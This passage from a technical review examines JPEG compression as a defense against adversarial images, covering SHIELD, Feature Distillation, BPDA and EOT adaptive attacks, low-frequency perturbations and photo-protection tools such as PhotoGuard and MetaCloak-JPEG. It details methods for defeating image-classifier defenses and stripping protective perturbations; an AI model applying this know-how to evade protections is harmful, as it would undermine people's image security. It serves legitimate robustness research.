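The abstract reports eliminating up to 94% of attacks in the black-box setting and up to 98% in the gray-box setting. The 98% comes from ordinary JPEG at quality 100, which restored 64.6 of the 65.8 percentage points of accuracy that the network lost to DeepFool. SHIELD restored 94% of the loss. Both figures are high mainly because DeepFool's perturbations were small, about a thirtieth as long as FGSM's. SHIELD's advantage was against the two FGSM attacks, where it beat JPEG at quality 20 by more than three points. It also kept 4.4 points more accuracy on clean images.

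Part of that advantage came from a programming error. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) found in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* that the released code also cropped each image to its center before classification. The attacks did not account for this cropping, which contributed significantly to the reported robustness.

The random choice of qualities contributed little or nothing to these results. Das and colleagues also tested an ensemble of eight retrained networks, each voting on the image compressed at its own fixed quality. It was 59.86% accurate against FGSM with ε = 4, slightly better than SHIELD, and 73.54% accurate on clean images, though SHIELD needed only half as many networks. SHIELD's randomness was meant to hinder an attacker who knew about the compression, but in every experiment in *Shield* the attacker knew at most the weights of the original network.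 The paper mentions BPDA as a possible threat and says it is unclear whether Shin and Song's attack would work against SHIELD.

SHIELD is fast, compressing all 50,000 images in 150 seconds, or 3 milliseconds each. Ordinary JPEG at quality 80 took 107 seconds, and median filtering took at least 14 times as long as JPEG. The 150 seconds don't include classification, which takes four times as much computation with four networks as with one. A simpler version, with three fixed quality levels and no retraining, came 16th among more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition for defenses.

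### Quantization steps chosen for the network

In *Feature Distillation*, Zihao Liu and colleagues redesigned the quantization table without adding randomness. They measured the DCT coefficients of FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies. The standard table is coarse only at high frequencies, so it leaves much of such a perturbation intact. In their test with a MobileNet, lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 reduced clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and FGSM still succeeded on 62% of the images.

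The defense sets its quantization steps according to the perturbation budget. A perturbation of at most ε per pixel changes each DCT coefficient by at most 8ε, so rounding with a step larger than 16ε should remove the change. For a budget of 2 gray levels, this means steps above 32.

Steps that coarse at every frequency would hurt clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured how widely each coefficient varies across ordinary photographs, reasoning that those with the widest spread matter most to a network. They gave the 15 most variable frequencies a step of 20 and the other 49 a step of 30. The standard brightness table at quality 75 has steps from 5 to 61. The new table is much coarser at the low frequencies and finer at the highest ones.

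The 16ε rule works only if the clean coefficients are multiples of the quantization step, and in an ordinary photograph they aren't. If the step is 30, a clean coefficient of 40 decodes as 30. An attacker who raises the coefficient to 48 makes it decode as 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 30. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a two-pass version, in which the camera applies the same quantization before the attacker gets the picture. The camera stores the coefficient as 30, the attacker raises it to 38, and the second pass returns it to 30.

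In static tests with six attacks, accuracy averaged 56% with one pass and 91% with two, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%. The two-pass version assumes that the attacker alters pictures from a camera the defender controls. A website that accepts uploads doesn't get this protection, because an attacker who supplies the file can skip the first pass.

For the adaptive test, Liu and colleagues ran 100 iterations of BPDA against the one-pass version with an Inception v3. They tried the standard steps and steps two and three times as large.

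| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| Color-depth reduction | 77% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature Distillation, standard steps | 77% | 10% |
| Feature Distillation, steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
| Feature Distillation, steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

*Feature Distillation* claims in its abstract about 60% accuracy under BPDA for a loss of about 1% on clean images, but no row of its results table shows both. Reaching 60% requires tripling the quantization steps, which lowers clean accuracy by four points. The version that loses only one point kept just 10% accuracy under BPDA. The redesigned quantization table is still a clear improvement over JPEG at the same clean accuracy, with 60% under BPDA against 0% for JPEG at quality 75.

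The 60% probably overestimates robustness. BPDA approximates compression with the identity function, which is inaccurate at quantization steps of 60 and 90, so the attacker wastes part of the budget on changes that rounding erases. In Reich's later tests, an attack that replaced rounding with a cubic function reduced accuracy to about 8% at JPEG qualities from 1 to 10, whereas BPDA left 45% at quality 10 in the table above. The comparison is loose because the networks and budgets differed, but it suggests that coarse quantization had weakened the BPDA attack more than it had protected the network.

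### JPEG2000

In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) replaced JPEG with its successor, JPEG2000, which applies a wavelet transform without first cutting the picture into 8 × 8 blocks and so leaves no block borders to confuse a classifier. They attacked an Inception v3 on 1,000 images, using FGSM at ε = 5, 10 and 20 gray levels and BIM at ε = 15. The attacks did not take the compression into account. When both codecs distorted the images equally, JPEG2000's best accuracy was 57.7% against FGSM at ε = 5, compared with 50.2% for JPEG. It led by only one point against BIM and trailed by two against FGSM at ε = 20. At maximum compression, it led by 51.1% to 22.9% against BIM, but the JPEG2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5, so that comparison partly reflects how far each program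 could compress. The published tables also omit clean accuracy, so they don't show how much accuracy either defense loses on unattacked images.

### Averaging over the randomness

An attacker who computes a gradient for one random version of an image may find that it is wrong for the next. The standard answer is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed to fool classifiers with physical objects. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. The attacker chooses the image x′ that maximizes

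E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

where t is a random transformation, E is the average over all its possible draws, y is the target label, and d measures the visible difference. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws several transformations at each step, computes a gradient through each, and follows the mean. For 1,000 flat images subjected to random rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the transformed versions. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

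Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a defense's random draws, doesn't work alone against SHIELD because JPEG's rounding makes the gradient zero in every draw. The attacker also has to replace the rounding with a cubic approximation or the identity function when computing gradients. Averaging then works well because each block has only four possible JPEG qualities.

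| Quality drawn | Quantization step | 12 decodes as | 15 decodes as | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| 40 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 60 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 80 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

The attacker can't know which quality the block will get, but the output changes by 10.25 on average, more than three times the attacker's 3-unit change to the coefficient. Lowering the coefficient to 9 instead would change the output by only 1 on average. Over 1,444 independently drawn blocks, differences from the average largely cancel. The attacker can therefore compress the whole image once at each of the four qualities instead of considering all 4¹⁴⁴⁴ possible versions. This covers every case that can occur in any block, although not every combination of neighboring blocks.

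Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this kind of attack on a simpler randomized defense, which compressed each whole image at a random quality between 50 and 100. Their network, Deeplab v2, labels every pixel of a photograph. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area. An iterated attack with a budget of 8 gray levels reduced the IoU to 15.5 without a defense, but only to 47.7 with random JPEG compression. When the attack averaged gradients over ten random draws and treated compression as the identity in the backward pass, the IoU with the defense fell to 19.7.

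The attacker did not need to know that the defense was JPEG. Perturbations averaged over random color shifts reduced the IoU behind random JPEG to 17.2, and perturbations averaged over random grayscale conversions reduced it to 17.4. Both were slightly more effective than the attack designed for JPEG. Arnab and colleagues also found that random blurring protected nearly as well as JPEG against static attacks. They concluded that JPEG is one of many operations that disturb perturbations not designed to withstand them, and that it has no special ability to bring images back to the natural ones, which Dziugaite and colleagues had suspected it did.

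### SHIELD against an informed attacker

Cornelius's five coauthors had all worked on SHIELD, and together they gave it the adaptive test that the original paper lacked. Cornelius and colleagues built their attack from Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG, using code that Shin shared with them. They replaced the majority vote, which has no useful gradient either, with the average of the networks' scores:

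(1/16) · Σ f(JPEG(x, q), M), summed over four qualities q and four networks M

where f gives the scores of network M before conversion to probabilities. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 gray levels, aiming for the class that the system considered least likely. They tested the results on SHIELD's random mixture of blocks, this time without the accidental cropping.

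| What the attacker has | Accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | |
| The architecture only, unaware of the compression | 38.1% | 0% |
| The architecture and the defense, but no weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| The defense and one of the four networks | 20.33% | not tabulated |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

The random quality settings gave almost no protection against an attacker with full knowledge. Only 17 of the 1,000 images kept their correct label, and 643 received the label that should have been hardest to reach. Keeping the weights secret helped more. Attackers who knew the compression scheme but had to train four substitute networks still reduced accuracy to 21.4%, though they never produced the label they had chosen.

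An attacker with access to a single SHIELD network could reduce the whole ensemble's accuracy to 20.33%, although Das and colleagues had hoped in 2017 that the other retrained networks would outvote the one attacked. Cornelius and colleagues traced this weakness to the networks' shared starting weights. The average cosine similarity between two networks' weights was 0.64, where 1 means that the weight vectors point the same way. They trained four new networks from scratch, which reduced the average to 0.42. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the targeted success rate, or the share of images classified as the label the attacker chose, then fell from 64.3% to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%.

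A budget of 16 gray levels is large, four times the one in the first table of this section. The paper reports no adaptive attack with a smaller budget, so it doesn't show how well SHIELD would do against an informed attacker limited to 4 gray levels.

### Compression combined with random distortion

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) tested several defenses against the same adaptive attack, BPDA. The attack used random target labels and 100 images that an Inception v3 classified correctly. After 50 rounds, accuracy was below 5% and targeted success was above 90% with JPEG, color-depth reduction, total variation denoising, SHIELD and pixel deflection, which randomly moves a few pixels and then removes noise. Among the earlier defenses compared, only Feature Distillation did better, with about 40% accuracy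 and targeted success below 20%.

That exception is doubtful. The paper's summary table lists Feature Distillation at only 10% accuracy under BPDA, the same figure that Liu and colleagues had published for their standard steps. Qiu and colleagues may also have tested a harsher version. They measured a root mean square pixel change of 0.134 for Feature Distillation, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.041 for SHIELD. SHIELD compresses a quarter of its blocks at quality 20, where brightness steps range from 25 to 255, so Feature Distillation's standard steps of 20 and 30 could hardly alter an image three times as much.

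Qiu and colleagues' own proposal started from BPDA's main assumption, that the preprocessed image looks almost the same as the original. If a random operation moves the pixels, the identity function is a poor substitute for that operation. If the preprocessing also includes a non-differentiable operation, EOT alone has no gradient to average. They therefore applied Feature Distillation, then one of two random distortions.

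The first, which they call Rand, was an existing defense that enlarges the image by a random amount, adds a random border of zeros and scales it back. As Sitawarin and colleagues point out, it had come second in the 2017 competition, but its inventors had not tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the transformations. Athalye and colleagues, in their paper on obfuscated gradients, reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 0% by changing pixels by at most 8 gray levels. The other, random distortion over grids (RDG), was new. It lays a grid over the image, randomly stretches or compresses the cells by up to 15%, and discards whatever no longer fits in the image.

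Qiu and colleagues allowed perturbations with a root mean square of up to 0.05, or about 13 gray levels. Their results for the two combinations were:

| Attack | Rand: accuracy | Rand: targeted success | RDG: accuracy | RDG: targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, up to the limit | 63% | 3% | 57% | 2% |
| BPDA with EOT, up to the limit | 54% | 9% | 58% | 7% |
| EOT ignoring the compression, 50 rounds | 20% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
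| EOT ignoring the compression, 10,000 rounds | 8% | 89% | 8% | 90% |

The abstract's claim that the defense keeps the success rate of the strongest attacks below 7% comes from the upper two rows, but the lower two contradict it. In those tests, the attacker averaged gradients through the random distortion but not Feature Distillation, then checked each candidate image against the complete defense until one worked. He and colleagues had used the same approach in 2017 to get past color-depth reduction.

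The attack that modeled only half of the defense did better than the one that modeled all of it. This is a typical sign of obfuscated gradients, and it suggests that BPDA with EOT failed because its substitute gradient was poor. The paper does not test a more obvious attack, which would use the distortion's exact gradient, since it can be computed, and a cubic approximation for the compression.

Qiu and colleagues considered the successful attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. But at that pace, the 50 rounds that gave 70% success against the version with Rand would take about six minutes. They also found that more compression slowed the attack: against RDG, reaching 50% success took 59 rounds with one Feature Distillation step, 538 with two, and more than 10,000 with three. Repeating the same rounding should change almost nothing, so the slowdown is hard to explain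 unless the added steps rounded more coarsely.

### The price of randomness

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad and colleagues add a random amount between −δ and +δ to every color value and then apply a squeezer such as color-depth reduction or a median filter. Versions of BPDA and EOT tuned to the defense defeated it. They also defeated the random cropping of Guo and colleagues and a method that takes a vote over 10,000 random points around the image. More randomness forced the attacks to run longer or make larger perturbations. Sharad and colleagues thought this might be enough protection when an attacker has to produce nearly invisible perturbations in real time.

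However, raising δ adds more noise, which eventually lowers accuracy. With color-depth reduction, accuracy drops sharply beyond a certain point because the noise pushes values over the rounding boundaries. It declines more gradually with a median filter, which removes much of the noise. On ImageNet, the best compromise was δ = 0.1, which can move a color value by up to 25 gray levels, a larger change than any attacker in this section was allowed to make.

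The random JPEG defenses hurt performance less on clean images. In the segmentation test, no random transformation changed the clean IoU by more than about 2%. Of the 100 clean images in the test by Qiu and colleagues, the network still labeled 97 correctly after Feature Distillation alone, 95 after RDG was added, and between 92 and 94, depending on the table, with Rand. The attacker mostly needed more computing time. Each step of the attack on SHIELD required gradients for 16 combinations of network and JPEG quality, so 20 steps required 320 gradient computations per image.

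## Perturbations built to survive unknown compression, 2018 to 2026

Cornelius and colleagues knew SHIELD's four quality settings and could compute a gradient through each, but attackers often don't know how a system will compress their images. They can instead put the perturbation into frequencies that every plausible setting preserves, which works only if changes to those frequencies are enough to fool a classifier. Much of the early hope for JPEG as a defense rested on the opposite assumption, that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency noise.

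### Attacks limited to low frequencies

In 2018 several groups began suppressing the high frequencies in their perturbations. Yash Sharma, who bypassed feature squeezing with Chen that year, helped win an attack competition by blurring the gradient at each step. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) considered two explanations for why this worked: low frequencies might be especially effective, or the attacker might benefit from having fewer directions to search.

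The attack applied the cosine transform to the whole 299 × 299 perturbation rather than to 8 × 8 blocks, used a mask to set some of the coefficients to zero, and transformed the result back. It optimized the perturbation with the mask in place, using iterated FGSM with momentum, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients. One mask kept the 128 × 128 lowest frequencies, or 18.3% of the total. Three others kept the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. The tests used 1,000 images and limited perturbations to 16 gray levels, or 32 for targeted attacks.

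Sharma and colleagues attacked the four best defenses from the 2017 competition. Each defense put a preprocessing step in front of several networks, including one trained on adversarial images. For the test, Sharma and colleagues put all four steps in front of that network alone. The fourth-placed defense used median smoothing. The other three used a trained denoising network, random resizing and padding, and a mixture of shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation. One test used a static attack, in which the attacker computed the perturbation against the network without the preprocessing.

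The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting, so the smaller search space cannot explain its success. It also beat the unrestricted static attack by a wide margin, and the preprocessing steps added almost nothing to the network's own robustness. A static attacker could therefore get past median smoothing without knowing it was there, by leaving fine detail out of the perturbation.

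The unrestricted attack did better than the low-frequency one against networks with no defense, because those networks are vulnerable at other frequencies too. The low-frequency perturbations were also visible at 16 gray levels, although they didn't change what a person would recognize in the picture.

The mask did not help on CIFAR-10 either. With a budget of 8 gray levels, the unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images against a network trained on adversarial images. The success rate fell to 46.4% when the attack was limited to the 16 × 16 lowest frequencies, and to 26.5% with the 4 × 4 lowest. The 4 × 4 block contains only 1.6% of the frequencies, but perturbing it alone still doubled the network's normal error rate of 12.9%.

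None of the four defenses used JPEG. The results probably apply to JPEG too, since it quantizes low frequencies most finely, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Which frequencies a network is sensitive to

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured networks' sensitivity to each frequency without computing an attack. They added a single wave pattern with a random sign to each image and recorded the error rate. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the very lowest frequencies on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

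The ImageNet test covered only low frequencies, with wavelengths of at least seven pixels in each direction. These correspond roughly to the nine lowest-frequency patterns in a JPEG block, where the quantization steps for brightness at quality 75 are only 5 to 8. Some of the waves cut accuracy to below 30%. They were fairly strong, with an L2 norm of 15.7. If that norm applies to each color channel separately, as the paper's definitions suggest, the typical change was about 18 gray levels. JPEG at quality 75 would hardly weaken such a wave.

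In another of their experiments, a ResNet-50 trained and tested on heavily blurred ImageNet pictures, which kept only the lowest 4% or so of the frequencies, was 70.8% accurate, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who stays within those low frequencies can therefore still interfere with most of the information a classifier needs.

Yin and colleagues also measured the spectrum of PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. In the text, they describe the perturbations for an ordinary network as concentrated in high frequencies, but in a figure caption they describe them as uniform. These descriptions are compatible because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a uniform spectrum has a larger share of high frequencies than the images do. For a network trained on adversarial images, the perturbations shifted toward low frequencies.

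Even if the usual attacks produce a lot of high-frequency noise, removing it with JPEG does not make a network robust, because the network has weaknesses at nearly every other frequency. An attacker who searches for low-frequency errors should find them easily.

### Differences between datasets

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the frequencies that matter most to an attack depend on the dataset. They ran PGD attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 8 gray levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for the others. For each attack they computed the gradient of the network's top score with respect to the perturbation, took its cosine transform, and averaged over the validation set. The gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies on the other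 two datasets. The pattern was the same with a different architecture, with resized images and with L2 attacks.

While designing Feature Distillation, Liu and colleagues had found that FGSM perturbations were spread almost evenly over all 64 JPEG frequencies. The results probably differ because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component. This turns a smooth gradient into a pattern with hard edges, which adds high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues mention this effect as a flaw in their own L∞ attacks, which were not strictly confined to the chosen frequencies.

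They then trained 36 networks per dataset, each time randomly deleting a share of the frequencies in one quarter of the spectrum. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10.

These results count against JPEG as a defense on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it quantizes most coarsely at frequencies the network hardly uses and mostly preserves the ones an attacker needs. On CIFAR-10, it can remove more of an ordinary perturbation, but it also removes fine detail the network needs to recognize such small images. Das and colleagues had already noticed that compression reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs.

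Maiya and colleagues blamed the early successes of JPEG and blurring for the belief that adversarial perturbations must be high-frequency. They added that most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, but this is only partly true of the JPEG experiments, since Kurakin and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues both used ImageNet. Dziugaite and colleagues also found that recovery fell off quickly once perturbations exceeded one gray level.

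The frequencies a network is sensitive to may depend on more than the dataset. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that these frequencies also depend on the network's architecture and training method. An attacker who knows only what kind of pictures a system handles can therefore make a reasonable but uncertain guess at them.

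Medium frequencies can be a better choice than low ones, because people notice broad patches of altered brightness. The master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* compared attacks by their success rate relative to the visible change, and medium frequencies did best, most clearly when the defender used JPEG. They are presumably low enough to survive quantization and high enough to be hard to see. The thesis's attacks also changed JPEG coefficients directly and could leave the color channels unchanged, which made high-confidence attacks more efficient than the usual attacks on red, green and blue values.

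### Finding out the quality factor

An attacker can sometimes look up the compression setting, because a JPEG file contains the quantization tables needed to decode it. For *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, the researchers sent images made from 3,000 ImageNet pictures through Facebook and read the tables in the downloaded files. Comparing these with the standard tables showed that Facebook had used quality 92 for most of the images. The researchers then built a differentiable JPEG layer to match the platform.

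Quality 92 is a mild setting, with brightness steps from 2 to 19. For a perturbation of 8 gray levels, the step-size calculation used for the OverFeat experiment gives a typical coefficient of 8. That is more than half a step at 51 of the 64 positions, so most of the perturbation would survive even without a matching attack. The quality setting matters more for smaller perturbations.

An attacker can't read the quantization tables this way when the classifier compresses images internally. Shin and Song had handled that case by attacking several quality settings at once, which multiplies the computation in every step. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) proposed searching for the right setting instead. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works and should therefore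 suffer most from a wrong guess. The table gives success rates and average distortion against a classifier whose weights the attacker knows.

| Attack | Distortion | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0665 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| With JPEG at one fixed quality | 0.0684 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| With a search for the quality | 0.1210 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

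The fixed quality in the second row was evidently 80. Including JPEG compression at that quality in the attack raised its success rate there from 10.9% to 66.4%, with almost no extra distortion. But at quality 90, where compression is milder, the same images succeeded only half as often as those from the attack that ignored JPEG.

Shin and Song's single-quality images had the same weakness, because a change that crosses a rounding boundary at one quality can fail to cross one at another, coarser or finer. An attack that minimizes distortion will tend to use changes that cross a boundary at the quality it targets, because they have a large effect for their size.

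Soares de Souza and colleagues query the target system once for each image and search for the quality setting that best suits the attack, then use the differentiable approximation at that setting. This avoids computing gradients through several quality settings at every step, but they left a comparison of running times with the older ensemble for later work.

The search made the success rate nearly the same at all three qualities, but the distortion was 77% larger than with a fixed quality. Some of the improvement at 70 and 90 may come from the larger perturbations alone. The published comparison doesn't include a fixed-quality attack with a distortion of 0.121, which would have shown how much. The method also assumes that the defender uses JPEG. Attacking a system that uses JPEG2000 would require another approximation.

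### Choosing which way each coefficient rounds

Most attacks compute pixel values, and saving the image as a JPEG can change those values enough to make the attack fail. An attacker who uploads a JPEG file can instead make the encoder's rounding part of the attack, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) did in *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*.

Suppose a coefficient is 23 and its quantization step is 10. The encoder divides to get 2.3 and rounds to 2, which the decoder turns back into 20. A 3 would be equally valid in the file, and the decoder would turn it into 30. If the gradient indicates that a higher coefficient raises the classifier's loss, the attacker stores the 3. The attacker can round each of the other coefficients up or down in the same way, choosing whichever value should raise the loss.

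Choosing which way to round adds more error for some coefficients than for others. Rounding 2.5 up or down causes the same error of half a step, so the attacker can pick the harmful direction without adding any error. Rounding 2.1 up to 3 causes an error of 0.9 steps instead of 0.1. In a smooth block, most high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, and raising them to a whole step would add visible ripples.

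Shi and colleagues therefore proposed two versions. Fast rounding scores each DCT coefficient by its importance for the attack and changes the rounding only for high-scoring ones. Iterative rounding repeats the process and adds a loss term that penalizes distortion. Both use gradients with respect to the DCT coefficients rather than the pixels.

The resulting perturbation consists entirely of whole quantization steps, so decoding the file can't remove it. Compressing the file again with the same tables and block positions should also leave nearly all of it in place, because every brightness coefficient is already close to a multiple of its step. Liu and colleagues' two-pass defense had relied on the same property, but with the camera rather than the attacker doing the first rounding.

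A defender who compresses the image again with different quantization tables can still undo some of the changes. In the example, the attacker moved a decoded coefficient from 20 to 30. Recompressing with a step of 14 turns those values into 14 and 28, which widens the difference from 10 to 14, but a step of 25 turns both into 25 and erases it. Adversarial rounding thus lets an attacker save an adversarial image as a JPEG file, but it doesn't by itself protect the changes from an unknown second compression.

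### Perturbing one's own photographs

Since about 2020, researchers have also used adversarial perturbations to protect people who post photographs. They add a slight perturbation before posting, so that a face recognition system can't match the picture to a name, or an image generator can't produce a convincing fake from it. Social media platforms routinely apply JPEG compression to uploads, which can weaken this protection.

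*TAFIM* (2021) trains a network to produce perturbations that protect pictures from face-manipulation programs. In early experiments, compression easily made the protection ineffective, so the method passes gradients through a differentiable JPEG layer during training.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, relied on frequency instead. They deleted one frequency at a time from 112 × 112 face images and found that recognition depended mostly on roughly the 20 lowest frequencies, and less on the next 20. JPEG mainly weakened frequencies above the 50th. This left a range of frequencies in which a perturbation could affect recognition and survive compression.

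The attack changes the network that supplies the gradients instead of filtering the perturbation, because filtering had weakened the perturbation in tests. A network trained on adversarial images relies more on low frequencies, and perturbations computed from it contain more of them. The attack uses two face recognizers, one trained on perturbations of up to 4 gray levels, which made it favor low frequencies, and another trained for a shorter time on perturbations of 1 gray level, which left it more sensitive to middle frequencies. It adds their two losses, with a weight of 0.6 on the second.

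The test used 3,000 pairs of photographs from the LFW dataset, with the same person in both photographs of each pair. A perturbation succeeds if the system no longer matches the pair. The network under test was different from the ones that supplied the gradients, because a person who posts a picture can't know which recognizer a stranger will use. The perturbation budget was 16 gray levels. LowKey and APF are earlier face-protection methods designed without regard to JPEG.

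| Method | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through JPEG at quality 75 | 72.30% | 73.87% | 70.10% |
| Gradient through JPEG at quality 50 | 73.60% | 73.83% | 72.20% |
| Low-frequency mask | 68.00% | 70.70% | 67.57% |
| LowKey | 83.41% | 80.70% | 78.70% |
| APF | 91.90% | 90.42% | 89.61% |
| Low-frequency network only | 77.07% | 75.66% | 75.96% |
| Low- and mid-frequency networks | 96.87% | 96.26% | 95.86% |

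The combined method had the highest success rate in every column and lost only one percentage point at quality 50. But compression at these qualities had little effect on perturbations of up to 16 gray levels. No method in the table lost more than five points, not even the two that did not account for JPEG. The combined method's advantage seems to come mostly from working better on recognizers that were not used to create the perturbations.

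A test on Face++, a commercial face recognition service, supports this reading. The attack algorithm behind the LFW results, run without the two new networks, succeeded on 34.69% of the pictures without compression and 35.92% at JPEG quality 50, so compression did not lower its success rate. Taking the gradients from the new networks raised these rates to 70.20% and 69.60%. APF, the strongest of the older methods, reached 65.30% and 67.96%.

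In Zhang and colleagues' table, images made for quality 50 have success rates of 72.20% at quality 50 and 73.83% at quality 75. This contradicts their statement that such images will fail at quality 75. Perturbation size probably explains the contrast with the Carlini-Wagner results. An attack that uses all of a large budget pushes the image well past the decision boundary, so it can lose some of its effect and still succeed.

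The method's success depends heavily on its large budget. Halving the budget to 8 gray levels reduced the success rate without compression from 96.19% to 68.56% against the recognizer in the table, and from 79.54% to 19.78% against a transformer-based recognizer trained on other photographs.

### Plain JPEG against PhotoGuard

Protection against image generators was more fragile. PhotoGuard, released in early 2023, perturbs a photograph so that Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, can't edit it realistically. Its simpler version targets the generator's encoder, which converts a picture into a compact internal code. PGD adjusts the pixels until the photograph's code resembles that of a plain gray image. Another version, which needs more computation, runs the attack through several steps of the generation process.

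In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) compressed the protected pictures before giving them to the generator. In one example, they asked it to put a dog into heavy rain. With the protected photograph, the result no longer looked like the original dog, and one paw dissolved into foam. When they first compressed the photograph as a JPEG at quality 65, the edit looked as good as one made from the unprotected picture.

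Much milder compression was enough to defeat the perturbations. The encoder version stopped working somewhere between JPEG quality 95 and 85, and the version that needs more computation stopped working between 85 and 75. Someone could cause this accidentally by saving a screenshot as a JPEG.

Blurring the pictures did not have the same effect as JPEG, which is surprising if JPEG works by removing high frequencies. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that blurring also destroys much of the picture, so the comparison doesn't show which frequencies the protection depended on. Rotating or flipping the pictures also failed, probably because the encoder handles such changes well. The generator did seem to begin preserving the subject when the pictures were put through a strong median filter.

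The evidence is a few examples judged by eye, with no success rates, so the quality ranges are only approximate. PhotoGuard's perturbations were also computed without accounting for JPEG. Its developers had suggested making them robust by averaging over transformations, and a differentiable JPEG layer would be an obvious addition.

Testing only very strong compression can hide this kind of weakness. Glaze, a tool that perturbs artworks so that generators can't learn an artist's style, had been tested with JPEG compression at three quality levels between 10 and 20. Compression at those levels damages the picture so much that the damage alone may keep a generator from copying the style. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommended testing between 65 and 95, where the protection might fail while the picture stays usable.

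### MetaCloak-JPEG

*MetaCloak-JPEG*, from April 2026, adds a differentiable JPEG layer to an existing protection called MetaCloak. It targets DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a generator one person's appearance from four to eight photographs. It is meant to make the generator learn the face badly even after a platform has compressed the photographs.

The method alternates between two stages. It first briefly fine-tunes a copy of the generator on the current protected photographs, as an adversary would. It then adjusts the photographs to increase the denoising loss, which is the generator's error when it reconstructs a picture from a noisy version. Each of 200 adjustments uses the average gradient over four random transformations. The method uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through JPEG's rounding. No pixel value changes by more than 8 gray levels in total.

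The paper states that about 70% of the random transformations include JPEG, though the proportions it lists add up to 85%. The rest are blurring, cropping and flipping, or no change. The quality factor starts at 95, and its lower limit falls to 50 over the first half of the run, because strong compression gave noisy gradients early on. The published algorithm restores the generator's original weights before the second stage begins, so the fine-tuning would have no effect on the perturbation. The accompanying text places this step after the second stage, which makes more sense.

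The main result is a "JPEG survival" of 91.3%. If δ is the perturbation before compression and δ′ is the difference between the compressed protected picture and the compressed original, this figure is

√( cos(δ, δ′) · min(1, ‖δ′‖ / ‖δ‖) )

The cosine measures how closely the perturbation keeps its direction, and the other factor measures how much of its length remains. Taking the square root of their product makes the result look better, since a value of 91.3% corresponds to a product of only 83%. A perturbation with an unchanged direction and 83% of its original length would get this score. The paper compares the 91.3% with about 35% for an "unprotected baseline," but an unprotected picture has no perturbation to preserve, so it isn't clear what the 35% measures.

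A perturbation can survive compression without protecting the picture. The paper estimates protection by the denoising loss, which should be higher when the generator has more trouble with the picture. PhotoGuard had the same budget of 8 gray levels in this test.

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
| 95 | 0.170 | 0.237 | 0.335 |
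| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 |
| 85 | 0.244 | 0.195 | 0.350 |
| 80 | 0.222 | 0.226 | 0.368 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 70 | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.305 |
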